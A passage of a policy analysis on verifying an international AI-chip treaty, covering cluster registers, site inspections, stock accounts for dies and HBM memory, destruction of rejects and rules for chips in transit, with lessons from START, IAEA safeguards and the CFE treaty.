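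The manufacturer's compliance staff audited the buyer that August. By then, according to the prosecutors, the group had filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but did not work. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, they allegedly removed serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the dummies and their boxes. The charges were unproven when announced, and the accused are presumed innocent.

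If the allegations are true, inspectors could have checked every sticker in the warehouse and found nothing wrong. Testing a few machines properly would have worked better. If 5 percent of the servers at a site are dummies, inspectors who switch on 60 chosen at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. In a warehouse, they may need a portable power supply and cooling, because the largest servers use far more electricity than an ordinary socket can deliver.

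### The register of chip clusters

Counting installed machines comes closest to measuring the computing power that people can use. It also lets inspectors test a machine where it stands. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what a record of such machines could contain.

The draft requires each state to keep a register of its "covered chip clusters", which are sets of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network.

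The words "more than" matter because many H100 servers hold exactly eight modules. The draft gives an H100 a performance score of 15,824 and sets the limit at 16 times that, or 253,184. Two eight-module servers reach this limit exactly but don't exceed it. A third brings the total to 379,776, and all three must then go on the register. The table applies the same test to two newer products.

| Equipment in one building | Computing capacity, in H100s | Memory | On the register? |
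|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers with eight H100s each | 16 | 1,280 GB | No |
| Three servers with eight H100s each | 24 | 1,920 GB | Yes |
| Two servers with eight H200s each | 16 | 2,256 GB | Yes, because of memory |
| One Vera Rubin board with two modules | About 17.7 | 576 GB | Yes, because of computing capacity |

The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so two servers of H200s exceed the limit. The two Rubin modules on a single Vera Rubin board exceed it on computing capacity, so that board would go on the register even though two whole H100 servers would not.

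Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because they estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the training computation at which their draft requires monitoring, and about two years to reach the amount it prohibits. The chips would also have cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. In their commentary on the draft, they suggest that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and that finding fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. They accept that the limit might have to fall to eight.

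The first register would be due within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. For each cluster it would list:

- where the chips are;
- their type and quantity;
- their serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available;
- the connections between them.

States would have to update the register at least every 90 days, so racks installed in a data centre the day after a January 1 filing might not appear until April 1. The draft narrows this gap by requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or abroad. The treaty's technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it.

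The words "where available" could let a state avoid identifying the chips it wanted to conceal. A final treaty should require an identifier for every chip and have inspectors assign one if it is missing. The register also has no entry for a chip's owner. That would matter if, for example, an investment company owned the chips, a cloud company ran them and a third company owned the building.

Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register and count as working chips until the technical body certified their destruction. The draft also bans salvaging or reselling their parts without permission. This would bring repair shops under the treaty, although inspectors would still have to find those operating in secret.

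The most obvious way around the threshold is to split up a cluster. A state could put two H100 servers in each of 100 buildings and have 1,600 chips without having to register any of them. The draft forbids states to break up clusters for this purpose or to rotate chips between sites to avoid monitoring. But it requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips, partly because the drafters expect few to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered. That expectation seems plausible for chips that hobbyists already own, but less so if a government is deliberately collecting loose chips.

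Under the draft, chips can count before they are installed. A set of chips can be a covered cluster whether or not it has power, so three boxed H100 servers in a warehouse would apparently qualify. The draft also tracks new chips from fabrication onward. A treaty that copied the register but limited it to running machines would lose both protections.

### How inspectors check a site

A register is only useful if someone compares it with what is in the building. Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure for doing this with chips that the United States has allowed companies to export. Officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security could carry it out, or private auditors could if the bureau created a system to accredit them.

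1. The company sends its export licence, a statement of what it uses the chips for, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving records. It also names the staff who will meet the inspectors.
2. On arrival, the inspectors check that those people are who they claim to be. In the 2026 case, one of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.
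3. The inspectors compare the number of chips with the records and read the serial numbers of a random sample. They test whether the equipment works and look for signs that someone has moved a label.
4. They take photographs marked with the time and place, and save copies of the site's inventory records.
5. They report what they checked, any discrepancies and whether the site needs another visit.

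The main difficulty is knowing what inspectors should find. Export records show how many chips a company has received, but not how many it has now, and the general US record-keeping rule doesn't require inventory logs. Data centres approved under a special US programme must keep such logs and report twice a year. The 90-day register would give inspectors a more recent list to check against.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers only to screen the equipment, then confirming a chip's identity through attestation while it is powered on. An installed machine is the easiest to inspect partly because it already has the electricity, cooling and network connection that attestation needs.

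Visits are expensive, so the paper also describes three cheaper checks. One is a live video tour, in which an auditor tells the site's staff where to point the camera and which racks to open. Unexpected instructions make it harder to pass off a recording or AI-generated video as live, but the paper rates this check as less effective than a visit.

Another method is to pick chips at random and ask their owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. Staff there would have to look inside the chips they received, because the owner could put a requested chip's number on a different one. A treaty would need a neutral office, since few states would agree to send their chips to a rival's embassy.

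The third measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server at a known location. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip can't be much more than 200 kilometres from the server. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Owners could try to evade the check by rerouting or delaying the signal, and it can't locate chips that are switched off.

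### Chips that wait for power

By late 2025 it was no longer safe to assume that data centres would switch on new servers within days of receiving them, which makes an installation rule more of a problem. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that a company could have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was his problem at the time, according to Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025). Microsoft lacked what he called "warm shells", which Tom's Hardware describes as empty buildings with power and water ready for use.

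Amazon had a similar problem in 2026, when it stored racks in warehouses because some of its American sites didn't have enough power. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026), drawing on emails seen by Business Insider, reports that the company expected to receive about $5 billion worth of NVIDIA GB300 racks in August and about $3 billion worth each month after that. One Amazon team complained that there was no clear forecast of when all the racks would be installed. A spokesperson defended storing finished racks as "best business practice".

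At an assumed round price of $4 million for a rack with 72 modules, $3 billion would buy 750 racks, or 54,000 modules. That is well within Baker's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a serious violation. The reports don't give the share of racks that were in storage, but a treaty that counted only installed machines would miss all of those.

Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data centre, but it now does so earlier. These racks would count sooner under a rule based on purchase than under one based on installation, but a company could change the date they start to count by rewriting its contracts. Ownership can also change while a machine stays where it is. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon was seeking to sell about $8 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to an outside investment vehicle and rent them back.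 A physical event, such as delivery to a site, would be a more reliable point to start counting than a sale.

Besides power shortages, a lack of buyers may delay the installation of some servers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of NVIDIA's chips.

These companies may all have had innocent reasons, which makes the problem harder for inspectors because a government that wanted a secret reserve could give the same explanation as Amazon. Like the builder of a missile silo, the owner of a server controls when the last step happens. A treaty could set a similar deadline and count a server when someone first switches it on or 60 days after it leaves the assembly plant, whichever comes first. But inspectors would then need to know when each server left the plant, which an installation rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

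### What late counting saves and what it misses

The main arguments for counting late are that it is cheaper and exposes fewer secrets. One visit to a large data centre can cover tens of thousands of chips. The treaty doesn't have to deal with failed dies and modules, and it is usually clear that the state where a machine is installed should be responsible for it. Foreign inspectors don't need to enter TSMC's plants, so its trade secrets are less exposed and Taiwan has much less to agree to.

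Data centres also hold secrets, including their customers' data and sometimes military work. The draft treaty would allow less physical access at sensitive sites and rely more on technical checks there. But inspectors who only want to identify the chips at a site don't need to see most of this secret information.

The objection to counting from installation is that hidden stock never enters the count. Suppose packaging plants make 100,000 modules and declared data centres install 90,000. If the treaty starts counting at installation and keeps no earlier record, its total is 90,000, and every serial number at every site matches the register. Inspectors would have no record to prompt a search for the other 10,000. With a list of serial numbers from final test, they could identify the missing modules and ask where they are.

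Inspectors could still search for undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with the equivalent of as few as about 10,000 H100s, from signs such as their size and electricity use. That is also the bottom of Baker's range for a serious violation, so there is little margin for error. But chips in storage use no electricity, and a state could keep them in an ordinary warehouse until it was ready to leave the treaty.

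Late counting is therefore reasonable for a limit on computing power in use, but a poor way to find out how many chips exist. Manufacturers could cheaply supply some of the missing information by reporting the serial number of every module that passes final test, without having inspectors in the plant. A dishonest manufacturer could leave some out, but under this system a data centre operator who wanted to hide chips would need the manufacturer's help or a convincing account of where the chips had gone.

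## Keeping account of dies and memory not yet packaged

If a treaty starts counting AI chips at final test or later, it needs a separate record of the silicon that has not reached that stage. This unpackaged stock consists of the finished wafers, good dies and HBM stacks that a company holds.

Every packaging plant keeps some unpackaged dies in stock, since its lines would otherwise stop whenever a delivery came late. A company may also build up a much larger reserve, known as a die bank, because memory is scarce or the packaging plant has no free capacity. A customer might also want to buy the last dies of a design before the fab stops making it or a government bans the sale. Dies take up very little room, so storing them costs little compared with making them.

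A reserve of dies and memory shortens the time a state would need to produce more chips. Epoch AI allows five months from the day a memory maker starts an HBM wafer to the day the finished AI chip is ready. A company that already has the dies and the memory needs only packaging and final test, which take about eight weeks. But it can't convert the whole stock at once. A plant that packages 50,000 two-die modules a month would need ten months to use up a million dies.

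### Huawei's stock of TSMC-made dies

The best-known die bank belonged to Huawei, the Chinese company that designs the Ascend AI chips. According to CSIS, an American think tank, Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies (*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, 2025). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put the number of dies above 2.9 million and called the purchases a violation of export controls (*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025).

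| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2025 | More than 2 million chips from TSMC |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | More than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, with the stock due to run out within nine months |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | About $500 million worth of TSMC wafers bought in 2024, with the stockpile modelled as fully used during 2026 |

The two counts differ by about 900,000 dies, enough for 450,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C modules, which have two dies each. Even allowing for the Ascend's lower speed, the difference is much larger than Baker's range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a serious violation. Outside analysts could establish that the stock existed, but they could not estimate its size as accurately as a treaty would need.

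The wording also makes the count unclear. The title of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* refers to chips, but the article quotes another CSIS report that describes the items as "logic dies". Two million dies would make two million of the older 910B, which has one die, but only one million of the 910C, which needs two. Tom's Hardware also found several inaccuracies in that report, although it thought the account of stockpiling seemed correct.

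Huawei also needed HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Seven million of those arrived between December 2, 2024, when the United States announced controls on HBM, and December 31, when it required full compliance. TrendForce, citing a CSIS report, says Huawei believed it had enough HBM for a year's production.

The number of modules a company can make depends on which part runs out first. A 910C needs two dies and eight HBM stacks. With a million dies and two million stacks, a company could make at most 250,000 modules, and half the dies would be left over. If it then obtained another two million stacks, it could make 250,000 more modules without producing any more dies.

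Patel and colleagues thought Huawei was in a similar position. They expected SMIC, China's leading fab company, to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Yet they forecast only 805,000 finished Ascends that year, including those with TSMC dies, because there was too little memory for the rest.

Epoch AI's estimate of the HBM left at the start of 2026 works much like the stock accounts a treaty would require. Epoch AI calculates in gigabytes, and the table shows its figures converted into stacks.

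| Step | HBM stacks |
|---|---|
| China's stock before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80 percent | 10.4 million |
| Minus stacks for about 300,000 910Bs | 1.5 million |
| Minus stacks for about 610,000 910Cs | 6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

The deductions assume that 20 percent of the memory is lost in packaging. At the same loss rate, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would make about 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 by adding memory it thinks smugglers brought in during 2025, but calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

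The answer is sensitive to the loss rate. TrendForce's account of the CSIS report suggests that about 75 percent of 910Cs get through packaging. At that rate, the remaining memory would make only about 215,000 chips, nearly a quarter fewer than at 80 percent. An inspector who had to guess how much material a plant had scrapped would face the same problem.

A stock account also has to record the type of each item. Epoch AI notes that most of the stored memory came in 16-gigabyte stacks, which don't fit Huawei's newer 950DT, so it assumes that Huawei would use them in more 910Cs. A total that combined these stacks with the ones that fit the 950DT would overstate how many 950DTs Huawei could make.

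Scarce HBM can limit chip output less than expected. Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs, which probably use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. A treaty that tracked only HBM would have missed those chips, so a treaty needs to keep account of dies as well.

On these estimates, the TSMC-made dies have probably run out by now. But for perhaps two years Huawei had a large reserve that would not have appeared in any count of packaged modules.

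### The balance at each site

Each fab, packaging plant and warehouse could keep an account for every type of die and HBM stack:

opening stock + receipts + production − shipments − verified scrap = closing stock

A die that goes into a module leaves the die account as a shipment, even if the plant packages it in the next room. Destruction is "verified" when inspectors have confirmed it.

Suppose a fab finishes 10,000 wafers in a month, each with room for 60 dies, or 600,000 candidate dies in total. It declares that 70 percent of them passed their test.

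| | Good dies | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Plus receipts | 0 | 0 |
| Plus production | 420,000 | 180,000 |
| Minus shipments | 400,000 | 0 |
| Minus verified scrap | 2,000 | 170,000 |
| Closing stock | 118,000 | 40,000 |

Staff then count what is in the store. If they find 117,000 good dies, someone has to explain where the other 1,000 went. Inspectors can also check that the two production figures add up to 600,000, because the design fixes the number of dies on a wafer.

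The nuclear industry has long kept accounts of this kind. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Uranium Conversion Plants* (2017) calls the difference between the recorded and measured amounts "material unaccounted for". This difference is never exactly zero at a plant that handles uranium as powder, liquid and gas, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is too large to be accidental.

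Chip accounts should be more exact than accounts of nuclear material handled in bulk, since dies can be counted individually. At nuclear sites where the material stays in separate items, such as fuel rods, IAEA inspectors generally investigate a discrepancy by checking whether the records are complete and correct, rather than by estimating measurement errors.

Inspectors would not have to recount everything on each visit. At uranium plants, they may seal the containers they have checked, then concentrate on those with broken or missing seals on the next visit. Sealing would suit a die bank that its owner did not expect to use for months.

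The IAEA guide also lists ways in which a conversion plant could hide diverted uranium. Several have a close equivalent in a chip plant.

| Method at a uranium plant | Equivalent at a chip plant | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Understate the material coming in | Report fewer wafers than the fab processed | Compare purchases of blank wafers with machine records |
| Report an accident that did not happen | Claim that a fault ruined a batch of wafers | Inspect the ruined wafers |
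| Replace diverted material with something less valuable | Put dead dies in the trays for good ones | Read the electronic identifiers and retest a sample |
| Overstate the loss in waste | Report good dies as rejects | Retest a sample of the rejects |

### Good dies among the rejects

Reporting good dies as rejects is the hardest of these methods to detect in the accounts, because every line can still add up. Suppose 72 percent of the dies in the example were really good. The fab would have made 432,000 good dies but declared 420,000, leaving 12,000 good dies among the 180,000 declared rejects.

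Those dies would be enough for 6,000 two-die modules, before any packaging losses. After two months, the state would have enough for 12,000 modules, above the lower end of Baker's range. If each module needed eight HBM stacks, the state would also need 48,000 stacks a month that were not recorded in the memory accounts.

Inspectors could catch the fab by retesting a random sample of the rejects. The chance that any one of them is really bad is 168,000 out of 180,000, or about 93.3 percent. The chance that 44 of them are all bad is that fraction raised to the 44th power, or about 4.8 percent. Retesting 44 rejects therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one good die.

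The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Inspectors choose at random from all 180,000 rejects, and the fab can't predict which ones they will take. Retesting a few whole wafers would be easier, but the hidden dies might all be on other wafers.
- The rejects are intact and the hidden dies are still among them. If someone has already taken the 12,000 away, the retest will find nothing, but a count will find only 168,000 rejects in the store.
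- The retest recognises every good die. If it misses one in five, the chance of finding any falls to about 91 percent, and inspectors need 55 dies to get back to 95 percent.
- The inspectors and the fab agree on what "good" means.

Finding one good die among the rejects would not prove that the fab had cheated, because a borderline die can fail one test and pass the next. If 1 percent of an honest fab's rejects passed a second test, retesting 44 of them would have about a 36 percent chance of finding at least one that passed. The treaty should therefore require a larger sample whenever a reject passes. In a sample of 1,000 rejects, about 10 would pass at an honest fab, compared with about 76 at the fab in the example.

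Cheating more slowly would not help much. A fab that hid only 1,200 good dies a month would probably pass any one inspection, but it would need about 17 months to collect 20,000 dies, enough for 10,000 two-die modules. By then, 44 retests a month would have had about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the hidden dies.

Inspectors could also check whether the declared yield is plausible. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that produces 70 percent good dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip would produce only about 12 percent good dies at 800 square millimetres with the same defect density. A fab that reported very different defect densities for two products made on the same machines would need to explain the difference.

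This comparison is too rough to distinguish a 70 percent yield from a 72 percent yield. Designers often build spare units into AI dies so that a small defect does not ruin them, which makes the expected yield harder to calculate. Yields also tend to rise as a fab gains experience. A fab could hide good dies by continuing to declare last year's yield, so inspectors should be suspicious of a figure that never improves.

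As with failed modules, a die should count as a reject only if it can't reach the treaty's performance threshold in any configuration. Otherwise the fab could stockpile slightly slower AI dies without breaking any rule.

### What START did with rocket motors

START restricted where some rocket motors could be kept, though it did not count them as missiles. Under Article IV of the *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* (1991), each side could keep solid-fuel motors for the first stages of mobile missiles only at sites where it produced and stored or tested such motors, and at the plants that produced the missiles. It could move the motors between these sites, all of which it had to list.

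The rule became stricter once workers had attached a nozzle, the part that directs the exhaust, to a motor. The motor could then be only at a missile production plant or a test site. Article V also barred the owner from taking it out of the production plant, with some exceptions.

A breach of this rule was easy to prove, because a motor found at an unlisted site was a violation even if the owner's totals were correct. START applied the rule only to mobile missiles, probably because they were the easiest to hide.

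A chip treaty could allow good dies only at listed fabs, test plants, packaging plants and storage sites. Once a plant had joined dies to memory, the unfinished module would have to stay at a listed packaging plant until it passed final test or inspectors certified its destruction. Good dies found in an unlisted warehouse would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to check anyone's accounts to establish it.

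The restriction would be harder to enforce for dies than for motors, because a tray of dies fits in a briefcase. Listing the permitted sites would make the accounts easier to check and give inspectors clear grounds for a complaint, but it could not replace the accounts.

### Where nuclear safeguards begin

The IAEA's full inspection system starts partway through the processing of uranium. Under paragraph 34(c) of INFCIRC/153, the document on which the agency bases its agreements with most countries, full procedures begin when nuclear material "of a composition and purity suitable for fuel fabrication" or for enrichment leaves the plant or process stage that produced it. They also apply when a country imports such material.

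States have lighter duties before nuclear material reaches the purity described in paragraph 34(c) of INFCIRC/153. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the procedures in INFCIRC/153 exclude mining and ore processing. Between ore processing and the 34(c) threshold, states must report exports and imports unless the material is for non-nuclear purposes. Countries that have accepted an additional agreement must also report on their mines and their holdings of less pure material.

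A chip treaty could take the same gradual approach. It might require production records alone for wafers still in the fab, notice of any shipment of finished but untested wafers, and full accounts for good dies and HBM.

The IAEA's experience also shows that the starting point can move while the text stays the same. According to a 2015 Stimson Center article, the agency had historically taken paragraph 34(c) to mean the output of conversion plants, which turn uranium concentrate into a form suitable for enrichment. In 2003 an internal document, Policy Paper 18, moved the starting point to an earlier product, purified uranyl nitrate.

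The change brought a Canadian refinery at Blind River under these safeguards for the first time. The safeguards began when workers added drums of concentrate to the production line, but tens of thousands of drums stored at the same site were still not under full safeguards. Those drums were in much the same position as a die bank under a treaty that starts counting at packaging.

By 2015 the IAEA was considering Policy Paper 21, which could move the starting point back to the mills that produce the concentrate. One reason was that some suppliers were advertising concentrate pure enough to make fuel without further refining. The Stimson Center expected several member states to object. The IAEA argued that it had the authority to make the change because the policy papers were internal documents.

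According to the agency's 2017 guide, safeguards at a conversion plant begin before the material reaches the legal threshold if keeping accounts at exactly that point is impractical or too expensive.

Drafters of a chip treaty could learn from this history to define items by what they can be used for, because a definition that names a particular product soon becomes outdated as technology changes. For example, "a die that can be packaged into an accountable module" would still cover a new design that used a different kind of memory. A flexible definition will lead to disputes about what it covers, so the treaty should also say who can reinterpret it, how much notice they must give, and whether a state can object.

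START's motor rule listed the places where a motor was allowed to be, and INFCIRC/153 defines the condition in which nuclear material needs full accounts. A chip treaty could do both by requiring full accounts from the wafer test onward and listing the sites where good dies are allowed.

### Rules for memory, rejects and destruction

The 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor the production of HBM as well as processor dies. Its optional annual limits on AI chip production are partly meant to stop states from stockpiling chips they could use after leaving the treaty. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. If that definition excluded bare dies, a state could stockpile dies and memory without exceeding its annual limit.

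The following rules would close most of these gaps.

| Item | Enters the unpackaged account | Leaves the account |
|---|---|---|
| Good die | When it passes the wafer test | When its module becomes accountable, or inspectors certify its destruction |
| Rejected die | When it fails the wafer test | When inspectors certify its destruction |
| HBM stack | When it passes the memory maker's test | When its module becomes accountable, or inspectors certify its destruction |

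A shipment moves an item from one site's account to another's, but the item stays in the state's overall total unless another state takes responsibility for it.

HBM should stay in the account until it is part of a working module, because packaging alone does not make the memory hard to reuse. Patel and colleagues say that intermediaries sent non-functional chips containing HBM to China after the US controls took effect. Notebookcheck describes reports that Huawei was getting around the controls by removing memory from products packaged loosely for this purpose. If HBM left the account as soon as it was in any package, a state could hide it in the same way.

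Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to China in a single month, which shows the risk of announcing a rule before it applies. A treaty could require states to report all HBM and die shipments from the date of signature, or from an earlier date if the talks were already public. This would not stop anyone from stockpiling before the treaty takes effect, but each state would have to include the stock in its baseline declaration, the list of existing items it submits at that point.

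The fab should destroy rejected dies only after inspectors have chosen and retested their sample. If it crushed rejects as soon as they failed, nobody could tell whether 70 or 72 percent of the dies had been good. Fabs may also want to keep a few rejects to study what went wrong, so the treaty could allow a small sealed collection at each site.

The 2025 draft counts broken chips as working until the technical body certifies their destruction. This rule makes sense for AI modules in a data centre, because the owner knows best whether a chip works and loses nothing by leaving a broken one on the register for a few weeks.

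The same rule could cause trouble at a fab. If the annex defined bare dies as AI chips, the 180,000 rejects in the example would count as working chips, along with the 420,000 good dies. The state would have an incentive to destroy the rejects quickly, perhaps before inspectors had taken a sample. A better rule would keep rejects in a separate account, outside the limit, and give inspectors a fixed period to sample them. Rejects the fab had not destroyed by a later deadline, such as 60 days after the wafer test, could then count as good dies.

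The draft would require destruction by an approved method, with a certificate for each case. The treaty would need a standard for what counts as destroyed, and the IAEA's glossary contains a possible model. IAEA safeguards can end when nuclear material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear activities, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". For a die, meeting that standard should mean crushing or shredding it, since a scratch or a broken connection might leave part of it usable.

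Weighing the fragments would be a cheap extra check. A silicon die of 800 square millimetres weighs about 1.4 grams at the usual wafer thickness, so 180,000 of them weigh about 250 kilograms. If 12,000 were missing, the pile would be about 17 kilograms too light. The fab could make up the difference with other scrap silicon, so inspectors would still need to count the dies before anyone crushed them.

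START required owners to eliminate mobile missiles by agreed procedures but let them choose how to make silo and submarine missiles inoperable. Dies and HBM are small and easy to hide, so the stricter rule for mobile missiles fits them better.

The draft's ban on salvaging parts without permission would be expensive when applied to memory. If a plant assembled 100,000 modules a month and 3 percent of them failed, it would have to destroy up to 24,000 HBM stacks a month. The technical body could allow a listed plant to recover working stacks while inspectors watched and return them to the HBM account under their original numbers. Any stack the plant damaged during removal would stay in the account until inspectors certified its destruction.

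## Keeping account of chips in transit

An accountable chip has to be on someone's account at all times, including in transit. Most modules make at least three trips before anyone uses them: from the packaging plant to a board maker, then to a server assembler, then to a data centre. If packaging plants produce 100,000 modules a month and each of these three trips takes five days, about 50,000 modules are in transit at any time. That number is well within Baker's range for a serious violation.

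### Three ways to assign a moving chip

Suppose state A has 60,000 modules on its account, state B has 40,000, and A sends 1,000 to B. A treaty could keep the 1,000 on A's account until B receives them, move them to B's account as soon as A ships them, or hold them in a separate transit account.

| Rule | A's account during the trip | B's account during the trip | Transit account |
|---|---|---|---|
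| Sender until receipt | 60,000 | 40,000 | None |
| Receiver from dispatch | 59,000 | 41,000 | None |
| Separate transit account | 59,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 |

All three rules give the right total of 100,000 if both states use the same one. If A subtracts the modules at dispatch and B adds them only on arrival, the total drops to 99,000 during transit and neither state is accountable for the other 1,000. If A subtracts them only on arrival and B adds them at dispatch, both states count them and the total rises to 101,000.

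Counting the modules against the sender's limit until B confirms that they have arrived gives A, the sender, a reason to choose a reliable carrier and chase a late crate. However, B can gain by confirming late, especially if it is close to its own limit. The treaty could give B 48 hours from delivery to confirm, after which the carrier's delivery record would count as a receipt unless B disputed it.

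If modules count toward the receiver's total from dispatch, B's total includes modules it can't use yet. That error is fairly harmless, but the rule also lets A lower its own total by announcing a shipment that never leaves its warehouse. To prevent this, B would at least have to accept each consignment in advance, and even then it would be accountable for goods it had never seen.

A transit account describes the situation most accurately. But if chips in it count towards neither state's limit, a state could avoid its limit by keeping chips on the move, or by calling a long stay in a warehouse a stop on the way. A transit account therefore needs a deadline, and a rule for which state's account the chips go to when the deadline passes.

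The sender rule looks the safest of the three, as long as the record also shows where the modules are. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the New START database listed a visiting bomber as "based" at its home airfield and "located" at the one it was visiting, and only the "based" entry counted towards the limits. A module on its way to B could likewise stay on A's account, with its location recorded as "in transit to B".

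### How START followed a missile on the move

A missile in transit under START normally belonged to the same country throughout its journey, so the question was where it was rather than who answered for it. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* limited each transit to 30 days. Under the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*, the owner had to report the movement of a non-deployed missile within 48 hours of its completion. The notice gave:

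- the number and type of missiles;
- the sites and dates of departure and arrival;
- the means of transport;
- the unique identifier of each missile made for a mobile launcher.

Since the deadline for this notice was counted from the missile's arrival, the other side might receive it as late as 32 days after the missile left. New START kept the 30-day limit but required notice within five days of any change in the number of missiles at a site, including a departure. It also required 48 hours' warning before a solid-fuel missile left its factory, so that the other side could try to watch by satellite.

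The New START form for reporting a change, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, had fields for the identifiers, the change in the number of items and the new total. The total is a simple check on earlier notices. If a site had 40 missiles and reported that two had left, but gave the new total as 37, the other side would know at once that an earlier notice was missing or wrong.

START was stricter when deployed missiles on road-mobile launchers moved to a new base. The owner had to give at least 24 hours' notice and complete the move within 25 days. A second notice, due within 48 hours of arrival, had to list the launcher's locations while it was outside its deployment area, with at least one for every four-day period. No more than 15 percent of these launchers, or five if that was greater, could be away for this purpose at once.

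A cap on the number of items in transit would also be useful for chips, because a state could claim that any chips missing during an inspection are in transit. Fifteen percent would be too generous, though. A state with 100,000 modules could have 15,000 away from their declared sites, which is more than the lower end of Baker's range. Advance notice of shipments is a better protection, since a state could not explain a gap by inventing a shipment after the inspectors had arrived.

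The official American commentary on these notices, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, explains that they were meant to help each side understand what its satellites and other remote sensors detected, and to prepare for inspections. A satellite might see a missile on a railcar but not chip modules in a box, so a notice about chips has to agree with the carrier's and receiver's records, and inspectors have to open some of the boxes.

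START also covered missiles that were in transit when it took effect. Each side had 30 days to supply the identifier and location of every missile for a mobile launcher, and it gave the destination for any missile in transit. Under New START, by contrast, missiles that Russia sent to a test range in Kazakhstan stayed on the list of the site they had left, and Russia kept ownership and control of them. Either method works if every item appears exactly once. In a chip treaty's baseline declaration, the sender could list each consignment with its destination, and the receiver could report it as an expected delivery without adding it to its own total.

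New START let a missile leave the count if its owner lost it in an accident, and that rule would be dangerous to copy for chips. A missile at the bottom of the sea is no threat, but a module that disappears from an airport warehouse probably still works. Lost modules should stay on the sender's account until someone finds them or inspectors certify that they no longer exist. This is hard on a state whose modules really were stolen, but otherwise any state could raise its effective limit by reporting thefts.

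### Rules for nuclear exports and European tanks

Nuclear safeguards are a closer precedent than START because they have to cover material that passes from one state to another. Paragraph 91 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/153 requires the exporting and importing states to agree on the point at which responsibility passes. The exporter is responsible until then, and the handover must happen by the time the material reaches its destination. A state does not become responsible just because the material crosses its territory or travels on its ships or aircraft.

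The last rule would suit chips well, because air freight often changes planes in a third country. Letting each pair of states choose the handover point would work less well, because chip companies ship along many routes. A standard handover point, such as the moment the receiver signs for the crate at a declared site, would prevent mismatches like the 99,000 in the example.

INFCIRC/153 also requires advance notice of larger nuclear exports, normally at least two weeks before the exporter prepares the material for shipping. Inspectors can then identify the material, check the quantity if possible, and seal it, but they may not delay the shipment. If something unusual, including a significant delay in transit, suggests that material may be missing, the state must send the IAEA a special report.

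The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, shows a different approach. It limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Article III left some equipment out of the limits, including:

- equipment still in manufacture, including the tests that form part of it;
- equipment held temporarily while it awaited export;
- equipment passing through the area from a starting point outside it to a destination outside it, for no more than seven days in total.

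The exclusions applied only if they matched a state's normal practice. If a state reported unusually many excluded items in more than two annual exchanges in a row, the others could ask it to explain why. Russia left the treaty in 2023 and the NATO members then suspended it, but its drafting is still instructive.

The seven-day exclusion made sense because the treaty covered only forces in Europe. A tank crossing Germany from America to the Middle East was not part of the European balance. A chip treaty would limit chips wherever they are, so a state on the route could leave a passing consignment out of its total only if another state included it. The exclusion for goods awaiting export would be a serious loophole, because most AI modules are made for export. A packaging plant could hold hundreds of thousands of them and describe them all as waiting for a buyer.

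### A shipment from notice to receipt

Article V of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval for chip transfers. In an international transfer, the two states would also have to coordinate with the technical body on "routing, custody, and receipt". The article doesn't specify which state is responsible for the chips in transit, so the procedure below adds the sender rule. Apart from the 14 days, the time limits are illustrative.

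1. At least 14 days before dispatch, the sender gives the technical body the number and model of the modules, both addresses, the carrier, the route and the dates. The receiver confirms that it expects them.
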